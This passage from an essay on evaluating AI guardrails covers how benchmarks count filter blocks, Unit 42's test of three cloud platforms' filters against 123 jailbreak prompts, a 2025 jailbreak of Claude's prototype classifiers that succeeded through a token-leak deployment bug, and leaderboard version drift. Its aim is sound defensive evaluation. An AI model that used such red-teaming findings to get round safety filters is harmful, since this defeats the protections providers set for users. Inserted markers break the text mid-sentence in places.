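This matters to a guardrail developer because the layer's own blocks may be treated differently. Suppose a base model refuses 5% of harmless prompts and the layer blocks another 5% with a polite message. The refusal checker will probably count both, for a score of 10%. If a frontier service's model refuses 5% and its API filter blocks another 5%, the service would score no more than 5%, although its customers lose just as many answers.

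The leading services on the benchmark have close enough scores for this to affect their order. In late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a risk score of 13.4, Gemini 4 Neon 14.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.6, all with margins of error between 1 and 2 points. By calculation, blocking another one in seven adversarial prompts at random would bring Fable 5.2 level with Astra. Scale AI's rule makes sense for studying models, since a blocked prompt gives no evidence of how the model would have answered, but it isn't suitable for comparing products.

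Artificial Analysis's safety index has a different mismatch. It tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without any safety classifiers. This makes sense for its stated aim of simulating a motivated attacker, who could download an open model and leave the filters off. But for a company planning to run an open model behind a guardrail, the index compares guarded proprietary services with an open model that lacks the guardrail the company would add.

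### A filter with nothing to catch

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested the filters that three unnamed cloud platforms offer to customers. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells competing products. The study used the same underlying model on all three platforms, set every filter to its strictest level, and sent 123 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. The tests date from before 10 March 2025, so the platforms have probably changed since.

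| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Jailbreak answers blocked at output | Harmless prompts blocked at input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 | 2 | 1 of 1,000 |
| 2 | 112 of 123 | 1 | 6 of 1,000 |
| 3 | 114 of 123 | 0 | 131 of 1,000 |

In the input results, Platform 3 stopped two more attacks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, 95 of which were mathematics questions, a trade few customers would accept.

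The low block counts don't show whether the output filters were useless because, as Unit 42 points out, the model itself had often refused, which left the filter nothing to block. Two blocks on Platform 1 would be a detection rate of 50% if the model produced four harmful answers, but only 5% if it produced 40. It is also unclear how many prompts the output filters were tested on. In one place Unit 42 says it tested them with the input filters off, which would expose them to all 123 prompts. Elsewhere it describes them as acting on prompts that had passed the input filter, which on Platform 3 would leave only nine.

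Using one model throughout was still the right choice for comparing filters, because it prevents differences in safety training from affecting the ranking of the input filters. An evaluator could measure the output filters by using a model that refuses very little, or by giving the filters a fixed set of harmful answers.

The study also shows that the same model can come with different protections. A company can often buy it from its maker or through a cloud platform, which may add filters with adjustable settings. Hossain and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-5 behind Azure's content filter. A developer who reports beating GPT-5 through one provider may not have beaten the service customers get through another.

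### Products or mechanisms

Comparing whole services as sold is reasonable because a customer gets the model and its filters together, and an attacker has to get past both. Removing the frontier service's filters would make the comparison unfair, since the guarded product would still have its own.

Testing the whole service can also catch failures that testing its parts would miss. During the 2025 attacks on Claude's prototype classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The cause was a deployment mistake that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

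*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that AI companies have mostly described their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a new model with its predecessor. Such comparisons can show improvement, but not how the model ranks against competitors. Governments and buyers can use a common test of finished services to compare them, even if nobody outside the companies knows why one service did better.

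The objection is that such a ranking doesn't explain the difference. A researcher, for example, can't use it to decide whether to put more effort into improving training or filters.

The ranking may not hold for other kinds of harm. Anthropic's classifiers in these papers target weapons, so a test of weapons questions mostly measures those classifiers, while results on fraud or harassment would depend much more on Claude's training. The same guardrail could do much worse than Claude on the first test and better on the second, so an overall percentage would depend on the mix of questions. Results for each domain would at least show where a provider's special filters are likely to be active.

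Developers can compare products to support a claim about the products themselves. But to claim that a guardrail layer works better than built-in refusals, they need results for the frontier model without its filters, which usually only the provider can supply.

### The same name on a different day

A provider can change its filters without changing the model or its name. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested guarded Claude Opus 4, and they differed in design, cost and the number of vulnerabilities found. A result for "Claude Opus 4" could refer to either system. Kirgis and colleagues found that the model behind a name can change too.

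Evaluators sometimes omit the version labels that providers supply. Scale AI lists two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March and June 2025, with risk scores of 54.9 and 61.7. The published margins of error don't explain the difference. A guarded product with a risk score of 30 would score 45% lower than the March version and 51% lower than the June one (calculated), and an evaluator could report either version as "Gemini 2.5 Pro".

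However, a changed score doesn't prove that the service changed. In a 2026 update of the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which the security vendor F5 publishes, GPT-5.4 Nano's score fell from 91.5 to 74.7. Three models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 family fell by 11 to 18 points in the same update. A downloaded copy of a model doesn't change by itself, so a change in the test or the hosting is a more likely explanation for those falls than a change in the models. It may also explain GPT-5.4 Nano's fall, which could otherwise suggest that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards.

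To tell whether a score changed because of the test or the service, an evaluator can keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines and include it in every round of testing. If the copy's score moves by more than chance would explain, something in the test has changed. If only the commercial service's score moves that much, the provider has probably changed the model or its filters.

Dates make such changes easier to trace. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives a measurement date on each chart and keeps a log of changes. Its reports from mid-November 2026 put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt for chemical misuse succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A developer who gets a very different figure in January can at least ask what has changed since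 November.

When the developer reruns the comparator alongside the product, alternating between them ensures that a change partway through affects both. Repeating a sample of the comparator's prompts at the end would show whether the service had changed during the test. Saving the API's error messages would also help, because a block by the provider's filter often appears only there and not in the text of the answers.
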